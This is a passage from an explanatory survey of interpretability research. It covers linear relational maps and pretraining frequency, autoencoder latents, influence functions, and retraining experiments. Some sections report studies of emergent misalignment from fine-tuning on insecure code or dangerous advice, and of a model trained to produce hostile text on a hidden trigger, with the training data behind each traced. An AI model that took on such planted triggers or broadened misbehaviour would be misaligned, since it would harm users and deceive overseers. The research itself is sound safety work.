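Probes can read the Othello board almost perfectly from a similar network, and editing the board in its activations changes the moves it predicts. These findings are compatible with Vafa and colleagues' result, although the two seem to conflict. With random labels, one board's label doesn't help predict the label of a similar board, so a board representation helps only if different move sequences leading to the same board produce nearly the same activations. Those activations probably also encode the order of the moves, and a network learning from 100 examples may rely on that order instead. On a more natural task, deciding which colour has more discs, earlier training raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent. Together, these results suggest that the network learned the board and uses it to predict moves, but does not automatically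 use it for new tasks.

In the opposite case, where a network behaves well but no matching feature is found, the usual reason is a limit of the search rather than a gap in what the network learned. A model that reproduces a whole novel has learned it, whether or not any latent stands for the novel. Likewise, a model that recalls facts accurately has learned them, even when no linear probe or map captures the relation.

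If a feature closely matches a property that never shows in the outputs, either the network does not use the feature or the tests have missed the situations in which it does. Tests can easily miss something. Vafa and colleagues gave three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and a few force values, without telling them that the values were forces, and most of the predictions for the remaining values were poor. These models had been trained on a great deal of physics text, and a question that mentioned gravity might have produced very different results. Researchers can use a feature to design a better test by finding inputs that activate it strongly and comparing the outputs on those inputs with and without the feature.

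## How often something occurs in the training data and whether a feature forms

A training corpus repeats some facts thousands of times and mentions others only once or twice. If training on the data produces a network's features, common facts should generally have clearer representations than rare ones. Researchers who have both the network and its corpus can test this by comparing how often something occurs in the text with measurements of the network's activations. Counting occurrences is a first step towards showing where a feature came from, because it links the feature to the text that trained the network and not just to text the network processed afterwards.

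### A linear map for each relation

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies factual relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals. It uses a method from Hernandez and colleagues (2024) to test whether a single linear map can take a network from any subject of a relation (France, Japan) to its object (Paris, Tokyo).

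Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which the network should complete with "trumpet". Let s be the activation vector at a middle layer for the last token of "Miles Davis". Let o be the final layer's vector at the end of the prompt, from which the network computes its answer. The layers in between compute some complicated function, o = F(s). Near an example subject sᵢ, derivatives give a linear approximation of it:

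F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The matrix Jᵢ contains the derivatives, which show how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Averaging over eight example subjects gives one map for the relation:

o ≈ W s + b, where W = mean of Jᵢ and b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

This tends to underestimate the slope, so Merullo and colleagues multiply W by a factor they choose for each relation. The map will also work for subjects outside the eight if the derivatives are similar for every subject, but if the derivatives vary a lot, the average may fit none of the subjects.

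Two scores measure the quality of a map. *Faithfulness* is the share of subjects for which the map and the network give the same top token, whether or not that token is correct. To measure *causality*, the researchers approximately invert W to find the change in s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", apply that change, and check whether the network now favours "guitar". Merullo and colleagues rely mainly on causality because a network early in training may give the same token for almost every subject, and a map that always produces that token would score almost perfectly on faithfulness.

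### Counting co-occurrences

Merullo and colleagues got most of their results from OLMo, a family of open models whose developers published the training data in enough detail to reconstruct every batch. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 subjects and objects from 25 relations, and counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. Training splits long documents into several sequences, so two names at opposite ends of an article may never appear in the same one. For GPT-J, an older model trained on The Pile, they didn't have the batches, so they counted co-occurrences within whole documents, which gives slightly higher figures. Text that contains both a subject and its object may not state the fact that relates them. For example, "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" could appear on the same page because it mentions another musician's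 trumpet.

Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences per pair (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). It was usually above 0.9 once that average passed about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B, though some relations below these thresholds also had good maps. Smaller networks may need more exposure, but three models are too few to be sure.

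Counts and causality both tend to rise during training, so they could be correlated even if neither affected the other. To check this, the researchers measured OLMo at eight stages, the first after 2 per cent of the tokens. Relations that had passed the threshold by then were already very likely to have good maps, so the length of training alone does not explain the result. But common pairs also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as probably appearing in more varied sentences. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would have required expensive retraining on altered data.

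The relation between stars and their constellations shows that a network can answer correctly without a good map for the relation. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but causality was only 44 per cent. The low causality is expected, since the pairs co-occurred only about 21 times on average in the training data, but the high accuracy is surprising. This may be partly because many star names contain an abbreviation of the constellation. In "rho01 Cnc", for example, "Cnc" stands for Cancer, so the network could work out the answer without having seen the two names together.

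The link with frequency was also weaker for eight commonsense relations, with a correlation of 0.42. Co-occurrence may be a poor measure for these relations, because a text can explain what historians do without using the phrase "researching history".

### Weaker correlations and other methods

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. Across 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence and 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. With so few relations, the 95 per cent interval around 0.46 is roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

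Their measurements may also have weakened the correlation. They counted names that appeared anywhere in the same document, and they matched exact strings, which misses aliases. *LMEnt* (2025) provides models that could be used to avoid missing aliases, because annotations in their training corpus mark the mentions of each person, place or thing. They also used faithfulness instead of causality. When asked which university people had attended, the network answered "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always gave that token would score 59 per cent, the same faithfulness they report for this relation.

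A measure that ignores the relation predicted faithfulness better. Rohweder and colleagues put each subject's name into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and used derivatives to rank the tokens that the network most readily associated with the subject. They then checked how high the network's answer to the actual question ranked. Across relations, this measure had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. They conclude that a good map depends mostly on how readily the subject's activations evoke the answer. Frequency could still be the underlying cause, since a network that has often processed two names together will probably associate them. The ranking also shows when the network confuses a subject with something else. For "rho01 Cnc", the top associations included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also a way of controlling machine tools.

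In one test, the network gave the correct capital for all 22 countries. The linear map reproduced the network's answer for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but for only five of the other 13, which appear less often in text. So even when a network recalls every fact, its representation of the rarer ones may be less linear.

Some low scores may be due to the method, which estimates a map from only eight examples. Earlier work with derivatives reported no linear encoding when the target was the answer's own output vector. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found such an encoding by training probes on many more examples. In three models, the probes' first choice was correct 53 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always choosing the most common answer.

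Linear readability also matters for later learning, even after controlling for some effects of frequency. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations such as place to continent and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so Paris and every other European place became "crab". They trained networks on the new labels for some places and tested them on the rest. Across 70 relations, the networks did better when a linear probe could read the original answers from their activations before this training. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models, and stayed between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for several other factors, including how well the network recalled the original facts and how often the subjects occur in pretraining text. The controls did not include co-occurrence, so frequency may explain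 some of the remaining correlation.

### From the network back to its corpus

If frequency affects the quality of these maps, we might be able to use them to estimate how often something occurred in an unpublished corpus. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression model to predict how often an object, such as "The Beatles", occurs in the training data. One version used only the network's outputs, measured by the probability of the correct answer and the network's average accuracy. Another also used faithfulness, causality and two related scores. They tested both versions on relations that the regression model wasn't trained on, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true number.

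On OLMo-7B, the version with the map scores was correct about 70 per cent of the time. Its predictions were off by a factor of about 8 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with 67 for the version that used outputs alone. The researchers then fitted the regression on one model and applied it to another. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Prediction | With map scores | Outputs only | Always guessing the average |
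|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, from OLMo to GPT-J | 65 | 42 | 31 |
| Objects, from GPT-J to OLMo | 49 | 41 | 41 |
| Pairs, from OLMo to GPT-J | 76 | 66 | 57 |
| Pairs, from GPT-J to OLMo | 68 | 60 | 67 |

Most subject–object pairs have co-occurrence counts close to the average, so a constant guess predicts them nearly as well as the map scores do. This makes pair counts look easier to predict than object counts. In one direction, the map scores improve on the constant guess by only one percentage point. Co-occurrence is still the best predictor of causality, but that correlation is between averages for whole relations, and it can be strong even if the scores are little help in predicting the count for any one pair.

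Individual predictions for GPT-J varied widely in accuracy. Given that Menangle Park is in Australia, the regression predicted that "Australia" occurs 2,986,989 times in The Pile, and the true count is 3,582,602. Given that the star Arcturus is in Boötes, it predicted 974,550 occurrences of "Boötes", 346 times the true count. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times, but the regression predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when the subject was Prince Harry. An estimate from one subject is therefore clearly unreliable, and averaging over several subjects would probably help.

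Even a good prediction is imprecise. If the regression predicts 10,000 occurrences, the true number is between 1,000 and 100,000 only about two-thirds of the time. The method may suggest that a subject came up often in the corpus, but it cannot show whether the corpus included a particular document.

### Concepts without a latent

Frequency also affects which concepts get their own latent in a sparse autoencoder. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fitted autoencoders of three sizes to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. To look for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model then wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description specifically named the concept.

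Researchers examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was always slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents (those that fired at least once in 10 million tokens).

| Latents in the dictionary | Live latents | 1/N, in occurrences per token |
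|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

A concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably have a latent in only the largest of the three dictionaries.

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether frequency in Sonnet's training data or in the autoencoder's mattered, because the two mixtures of text were very similar. But in their results, the threshold changed with the size of the dictionary while the network stayed the same, so it can't be the threshold for what the network learned. Sonnet could also list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. The others may each be represented by several latents, just as latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would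 together identify New York City.

A theoretical model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows why autoencoders neglect rare features. Suppose that feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ, and that using nᵢ latents for it leaves an error proportional to nᵢ^(−β). The total error is smallest when

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β))

The autoencoder therefore uses many latents for common features and may run out before it reaches the rare ones. Most of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders similarly recovered mainly the common planted features. If frequency falls with rank i as i^(−(1+α)) and α is larger than β, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the number of latents. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, an autoencoder with ten times as many latents would find only 5.6 times as many features.

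Very common words need not have the most latents of their own. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that, in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 66.5 per cent of single-token latents respond to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency, and only 5.7 per cent to the top 1,000. The paper infers that single-token latents favour words of middling frequency. However, the top 1,000 tokens are only about 2 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary, so they too have more of these latents than their share of the vocabulary would predict. Tokens ranked below 10,000 have far fewer, since they make up 80 per cent of the vocabulary but have 27.8 per cent of the latents.

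Chance also affects whether a concept gets a latent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, fitted autoencoders with 131,000 latents to the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30 per cent of the latents were shared across the autoencoders. A concept with no latent in one autoencoder may therefore have one in another of the same size.

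A shortage of examples in the autoencoder's own data can have the same effect. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) failed to find a latent for birds with purple underparts, and attributes the failure to how few of the photographs showed such birds. As a remedy, *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes building specialised autoencoders for rare concepts in a particular domain.

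### Word statistics and the arrangement of features

Corpus statistics can also explain how representations are arranged relative to one another. In many language models, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this circle from how often words occur near each other. They start with word embeddings, simple models that give each word one vector and learn only from co-occurrence. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is

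Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the words' frequencies and Pᵢⱼ is how often they occur together. M is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and about 0.67 if they occur together twice that often.

For months, M depends almost entirely on the gap between them. January co-occurs with February more than with August, and July has a similar relationship with its own neighbours. Write C(d) for the value of M at a gap of d months, and number the months from 1 to 12. Multiplying the table of M by a wave that repeats once a year then only rescales the wave:

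Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12)

The same holds for the sine, with the same λ, so both waves are eigenvectors of the table. Word embeddings take their coordinates from the eigenvectors with the largest λ. Because nearby months co-occur most, the slowest waves have the largest λ. Each month's two main coordinates are therefore the cosine and sine of its position in the year, which puts the months on a circle. The predicted shape closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

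Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, give a similar account of categories. Words that are close in a hierarchy, such as "tree" and "plant", co-occur more often than distant ones. They predict from this that the main directions first separate plants from animals, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this pattern in word embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. Earlier researchers had observed that the direction from a category to its subcategory is nearly perpendicular to the category's own direction, and explained this by its usefulness to the network. A model based only on co-occurrence reproduces this arrangement, so the arrangement alone is not evidence that the network has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

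Strictly speaking, these derivations apply only to word embeddings, not transformers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the average pattern of attention in real language models correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which may link the derivations to transformers.

Correlations between words can also affect what a representation responds to. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists of the words that occur in Wikipedia passages. The autoencoder could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when given that word alone, but did much better when the input included related words from the same passage. The related words helped in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles". A network may therefore represent a rare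 word partly through the words that usually occur with it.

However, finding a circle or a map does not prove that co-occurrence produced it. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities. The task still led the network to arrange the cities as a map, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training with an R² of 0.98.

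Even when co-occurrence does explain an arrangement, it may be hard to say which text was responsible. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia counts and recomputed the word embeddings. The months (leaving out the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words carry information about the season. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order. Counting sentences that mention two months would therefore have identified text that the circle does not need. Merullo and colleagues' threshold of 1,000 co-occurrences has the same problem, since the total does not show which co-occurrences mattered. To find that out, researchers have to change the training data or estimate what such a change would do.

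## Tracing a feature to the training examples behind it

Bricken and colleagues liken evidence that a network uses a property to evidence from influence functions, but the two explain an output differently. If their one-layer model continues a string of nucleotides, the DNA feature shows that the output depended partly on the text being DNA. An influence function scores every document in The Pile by how much it contributed to making that output likely. One can't tell from the feature which documents produced it, or from the scores what the high-scoring documents have in common. Anthropic describes the study of single units as bottom-up and influence functions as top-down, and expects the two to meet in the middle. Newer methods try to combine them by calculating how training examples influence a feature.

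### What an influence function calculates

Training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss R(θ) over all examples as small as possible. At the minimum, the slope ∇R is zero. Now suppose that one example z gets a little extra weight ε. Training then minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L is the loss on that example, and the weights settle where the total slope is zero again:

∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0

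Close to the old minimum, the slope of R grows in proportion to the distance Δθ that the weights have moved, so ∇R ≈ HΔθ. The matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which describe how sharply it curves. Solving for the movement gives

Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L

Let φ be any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, such as the probability of an output. Its change is roughly ∇φᵀΔθ, and dividing by ε gives the influence of z on φ:

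I = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the loss on z fastest, and the minus sign is there because training moves the weights the opposite way. H⁻¹ converts this direction into a change in the weights, which is small where the other examples constrain the weights tightly and large where they hardly constrain them. ∇φ gives the effect of that change on φ.

With only one weight, the matrices become ordinary numbers. If ∇φ = 3, H = 2 and ∇L = −0.4, then

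I = −3 × (1/2) × (−0.4) = 0.6

Giving z an extra weight of 0.01 moves the network's weight by 0.002 and raises φ by about 0.006. Removing an example from a set of n is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/n, so removing z from a set of a million examples would lower φ by 0.0000006. A positive influence means that z makes the prediction worse if φ is the loss on a test example, or that z strengthens the feature if φ is a feature's activation.

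The formula is reliable only for small changes. Suppose the average loss is θ², the loss on z is (θ − 0.2)² and φ is 3θ, which fits the numbers above. With an extra weight of 0.01, the exact rise in φ is 0.00594, very close to the estimate. With an extra weight of 1, φ rises by 0.3, half the formula's estimate.

### Approximations in large networks

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. The gradient for each weight is the product of an input to the layer and a gradient at the layer's output. A method called K-FAC treats these two factors as independent, which lets it replace the huge matrix with two smaller ones, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. In this example each has only a million entries, and inverting them separately gives the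 inverse of the whole approximation. A refinement called EK-FAC also measures the actual size of the gradients along the approximation's main directions and corrects the curvature to match.

The derivation also assumes that training reached a true minimum. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain that researchers usually stop training earlier, at a point where the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedy they describe is to use a version of the Hessian that cannot have negative curvature and add a small constant λ to it, called damping. This constant can greatly change the computed influence. In the one-weight case with H = 0.01 instead of 2, the influence would be 120 without damping and about 11 with λ = 0.1.

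Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply EK-FAC to influence functions, using language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They checked the influence scores against the proximal Bregman response function instead of retraining the models. This function measures how a trained network responds to a change in a training example's weight when its parameters and outputs must stay close to their current values. Good agreement therefore shows that the approximation is accurate for this response, but does not show that it predicts what a network trained from scratch without the example would do.

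Retraining a network without one document is a noisy way to check that document's score, because changing the random seed can alter the network more than removing the document does. Researchers therefore often test the scores on groups of examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 retrained copies of GPT-2, each trained on a different half of a small corpus. It adds up the scores of the examples in each half, uses the totals to predict how the copies will rank by their loss on a given passage, and compares the predicted ranking with the real one.

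Adding up the scores of individual examples can underestimate their combined effect when the examples are interchangeable. Suppose a feature forms if the corpus includes at least one of two large genetics files. Removing either file alone changes nothing, so each may get a score near zero, but removing both prevents the feature from forming.

### Whether influential examples contain the property

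Even an accurate score does not show that an example matters *because of* the property being studied. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this by training pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that contain a given property. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then checked whether influence functions found the removed sentences.

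One property they tested was the use of words such as "anymore", which is correct in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". In the largest model, filtering lowered accuracy on such pairs from 86 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. To isolate the property, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one. Of the ten sentences with the largest difference, up to 51 per cent contained the property. The best result for any grammatical property was 86 per cent, and for reflexives such as "himself" only 30 per cent. BM25, a simple search for shared words, found the reflexives every time.

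For facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, the figure was at most 35 per cent in one corpus and 26 per cent in Wikipedia. This is still far better than chance. If 100 sentences out of 5 million mention both names in a fact, ten sentences picked at random would include one of them about once in 5,000 tries. But most of the influential sentences for facts in Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to how they normalised the scores, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

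The filtering also affected facts less than one might expect. The model trained on the full Wikipedia corpus gave correct answers for about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the corpus supported, and training without the sentences that mention both names eliminated only 261 of these. The filter may have missed sentences that use other names or pronouns, and related facts may have been enough to predict some answers. Either way, a network can often answer correctly without training on the sentences that most obviously state the fact.

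Low precision doesn't necessarily mean that the scores are wrong, because text without the property may help a network learn it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculated how training sentences influenced the learning of 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and trained again from the same starting weights. For comparison, they did another run in which they removed random sentences matched for length and word frequency.

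Removing the influential sentences did more damage for all 15 patterns and all five starting points. The extra loss of accuracy ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The largest losses were generally on patterns that the original models had not learned well. The effect was fairly specific: removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the influential sentences that did not contain the pattern.

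These results make it risky to infer a feature's source from its label. For example, some of the documents that most helped the DNA feature form might contain other long strings of capital letters instead of DNA sequences, and a count of genetics papers would miss them.

### Calculating influence on a feature

Influence functions work for any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, including a feature's activation. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, take a direction v in one layer and use its activation on a chosen text x as the quantity to explain:

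φ = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the network's activation vector for the text x. The rest of the formula stays the same, so the score estimates how much each training example strengthens or weakens the direction's activation on x. For the DNA feature, v would be direction 2937 and x would be a line of nucleotides. A researcher still has to choose x, but the wording of a particular output no longer determines the score.

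Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave much more broadly. They used four datasets: extreme political opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong answers to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on each dataset and ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil" or for sycophancy. Then they removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

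Removing the highest-ranked examples lowered the rating substantially, and training on only those examples raised it. In some cases, training on the top 10 to 20 per cent produced a model that behaved worse than one trained on the whole dataset. For insecure code, the rating for "evil" was close to 1 after training on the whole dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions did, although a method that needs less compute was best at finding the examples behind sycophancy in two of the datasets.

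These experiments provide good evidence that the selected examples changed the models' behaviour, but less evidence about where the directions came from, because the researchers took the directions from models that existed before this training. The examples made a trait more active, but the model may have learned to represent that trait from different text in its original training.

The researchers also compared ordinary influence functions with Concept Influence on a single prompt about revenge, grouping the training examples by the autoencoder latents active on them. Ordinary influence functions highlighted groups for legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence highlighted groups for slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which seem more relevant to the trait. The paper reports that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times as high under Concept Influence, but this ratio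 means little because one method measures effects on a loss and the other on an activation, so the scores have different units.

### Cheaper scores based on the direction

Influence functions need a gradient for every training example, as well as an approximate inverse of the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper scores by dropping parts of the formula. If H is replaced by the identity matrix, which ignores how tightly other examples hold the weights, the score becomes, apart from its sign,

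v · M g

The vector g is the gradient of the loss on the training example with respect to the activations. The matrix M describes how much a weight change that alters the activations on the training text also alters them on the test text. Replacing M with the identity matrix as well leaves v · g, which measures whether the training example pushes the activations along v.

*Projection difference* doesn't use gradients. It measures the difference along v between the activations for the response in the training data and those for the response the model would have given. The *vector filter* uses only the response in the training data, so the model doesn't need to generate anything. The table gives the time for 1,000 examples.

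| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The real gap is larger, because the times for the last two methods leave out the work of approximating the inverse Hessian.

The methods that need less compute did well when the training text resembled the behaviour in the test, as with extreme opinions and "evil" answers. They did much worse on the maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. This is probably because they replace the matrix M with the identity, which assumes that a change in the activations on one text carries over in full to every other text. A wrong sum does not look evil and may not activate the direction at all, but training on many wrong sums can still make the model behave badly elsewhere. The vector filter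 misses these examples because it selects only text on which the direction is already active, which is closer to collecting a feature's strongest examples than to estimating the effect of training on them.

The vector filter can still be the best practical choice. In a test on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations, fine-tuning a model on all the English data raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on just the 5 per cent of conversations that the filter ranked as safest produced the same score of 67 with an "evil" rating of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on very small selections, though within the margin of error, and better on selections above 10 per cent.

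### When a unit forms

Explaining how a unit came to exist requires experiments on the original training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) reports such experiments on Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. The experiments mainly targeted attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, rather than features. These included induction heads and previous-token heads. If a text contains "A B" and then "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more likely to come next. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one.

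For an induction head, φ measures how much the head raises the score of the correct token on random sequences that repeat. Because the tokens are random, the head can succeed only by copying. Chen and colleagues calculate influence using only the head's own weights, which makes the Hessian much smaller but leaves out indirect effects. For example, an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so the calculation would assign little influence to text that matters only because it helps the earlier head form.

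They scored all the training text from the period in which each head forms, about a million samples for the smallest model. They then retrained the models over this period with up to about 10 per cent of the samples removed or repeated, choosing either the most influential samples or the same number at random. Removing the influential samples delayed or weakened the head, and repeating them made it form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had almost no effect.

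The most influential samples were highly repetitive. Many were LaTeX or XML, including settings files that repeat nearly the same block of characters many times. Others were computer code, database records or meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". This fits the function of an induction head, but the scores might merely reflect repetition. To test this, the researchers used control samples that matched the selected samples in repeated token pairs and triples, subject area and entropy. Repeating the selected samples still had a stronger effect than repeating the controls.

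Samples selected for one induction head also affected the others, so the samples seem to support copying in general rather than a particular head. The researchers then had a language model describe the patterns in the top samples from the smallest model and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this artificial text raised the induction scores of all four models by about 10 to 16 per cent by the end of the period studied.

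However, the models eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed or repeated the influential samples, so the selected text affected when the heads formed much more than whether they formed. In another run, the heads kept developing even when the researchers randomly excluded 95 per cent of the samples in the period. Influential samples were also spread evenly through training, with no sudden increase just before the heads appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that an induction head depends on the training text as a whole, and that each sample of repetitive text only provides more of what the head needs.

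Conclusions about a feature's source can depend on when in training researchers measure it. If they removed the repetitive text and measured the heads only in the middle of training, the heads would seem to depend on that text, but measurements at the end would suggest that other text could take its place.

A network may also shift a function from one unit to another. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became much weaker after an intervention while others became stronger. Someone who tracked only one of the weakened heads could wrongly conclude that the model had lost an ability.

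### Autoencoder latents as targets

The evidence on sparse autoencoder latents is still preliminary. Chen and colleagues show the most influential training samples for two latents in Pythia-70m. One latent is associated with mathematical LaTeX, and its samples contain LaTeX. The other is associated with line breaks and formatting, as are its samples. They did not retrain the model without these samples. Searching for text that activates the two latents might return much the same samples, so these examples do not yet show that measuring influence reveals more than such a search would.

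The weights suggested for latents are also a problem, because the original training never changed them. They are the encoder and decoder weights of an autoencoder that researchers fit to the finished network. For an attention head, the calculation uses the head's own weights, which the original training did adjust. To show which documents made the network represent LaTeX, the calculation would have to include the network's own weights in the layers before the latent, as Concept Influence can.

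Kowal and colleagues tried Concept Influence on similar units in a small model that they trained to produce hostile text in response to a certain trigger. They used crosscoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, to find features that emerged only after this training. They then ranked the training examples by their influence on these features, without using any information about the trigger. The ranking separated the examples with the trigger from the rest almost perfectly, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.95. The researchers could check the ranking because they knew which examples contained the trigger, which makes this test more informative than a list of plausible examples. But the test was easy, since every harmful example contained the same unusual string.

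Another approach traces changes in how a set of latents relates to behaviour. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used 75 latents, each with its own coefficient, to predict how likely Llama 3.2 3B is to refuse a request. They then took a single training step on each of 200 example conversations and calculated how that step would change the coefficients. A step can change them by affecting when the latents are active or how likely the model is to refuse.

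Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended latents raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with using all the examples. But on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the 75 latents predicted refusals correctly 69.6 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 68 per cent from always giving the more common answer. Even an accurate account of what changes the coefficients may therefore explain little about what changes the model's refusals.

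### Retraining on altered data

The most direct way to test whether certain documents are the source of a feature is to retrain the network without them and measure the result. Counting occurrences in the corpus shows only a correlation, and an influence score only estimates what would happen if the data changed. Retraining doesn't depend on an approximate Hessian or on the assumption that the effects of individual documents add up.

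For the DNA feature, a researcher could retrain the model twice, once without the documents with the highest influence and once without an equal number of random documents of similar length and type. Using the same starting weights and data order in both runs, as Dai and colleagues did, reduces differences unrelated to the missing text. Repeating the comparison from several starting points would show how much the remaining differences vary by chance.

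Measuring the feature in the new network is harder than measuring accuracy. Direction 2937 belongs to the original network, and the new one may represent DNA equally well using a different direction. The researcher would have to fit a new autoencoder and look for the latent that best matches the DNA proxy. The text used to fit the autoencoder should be the same in every run and include plenty of DNA. The autoencoder may still miss the feature, so a probe trained on labelled DNA would be a useful second measure.

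If removing the selected documents weakens the feature much more than removing random ones does, those documents contributed to it. If the feature is equally strong in both cases, the selected documents were not necessary, but they may still have produced it in the original network, with other documents producing it when they were removed. Removing larger groups can reveal such substitutes, but it also changes more of the corpus. For this reason, Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove every mention of very common names such as "France". Even their narrower filter had side effects. For example, removing "Warsaw" could help a model name Prague as the Czech capital, because a competing answer had become less likely.

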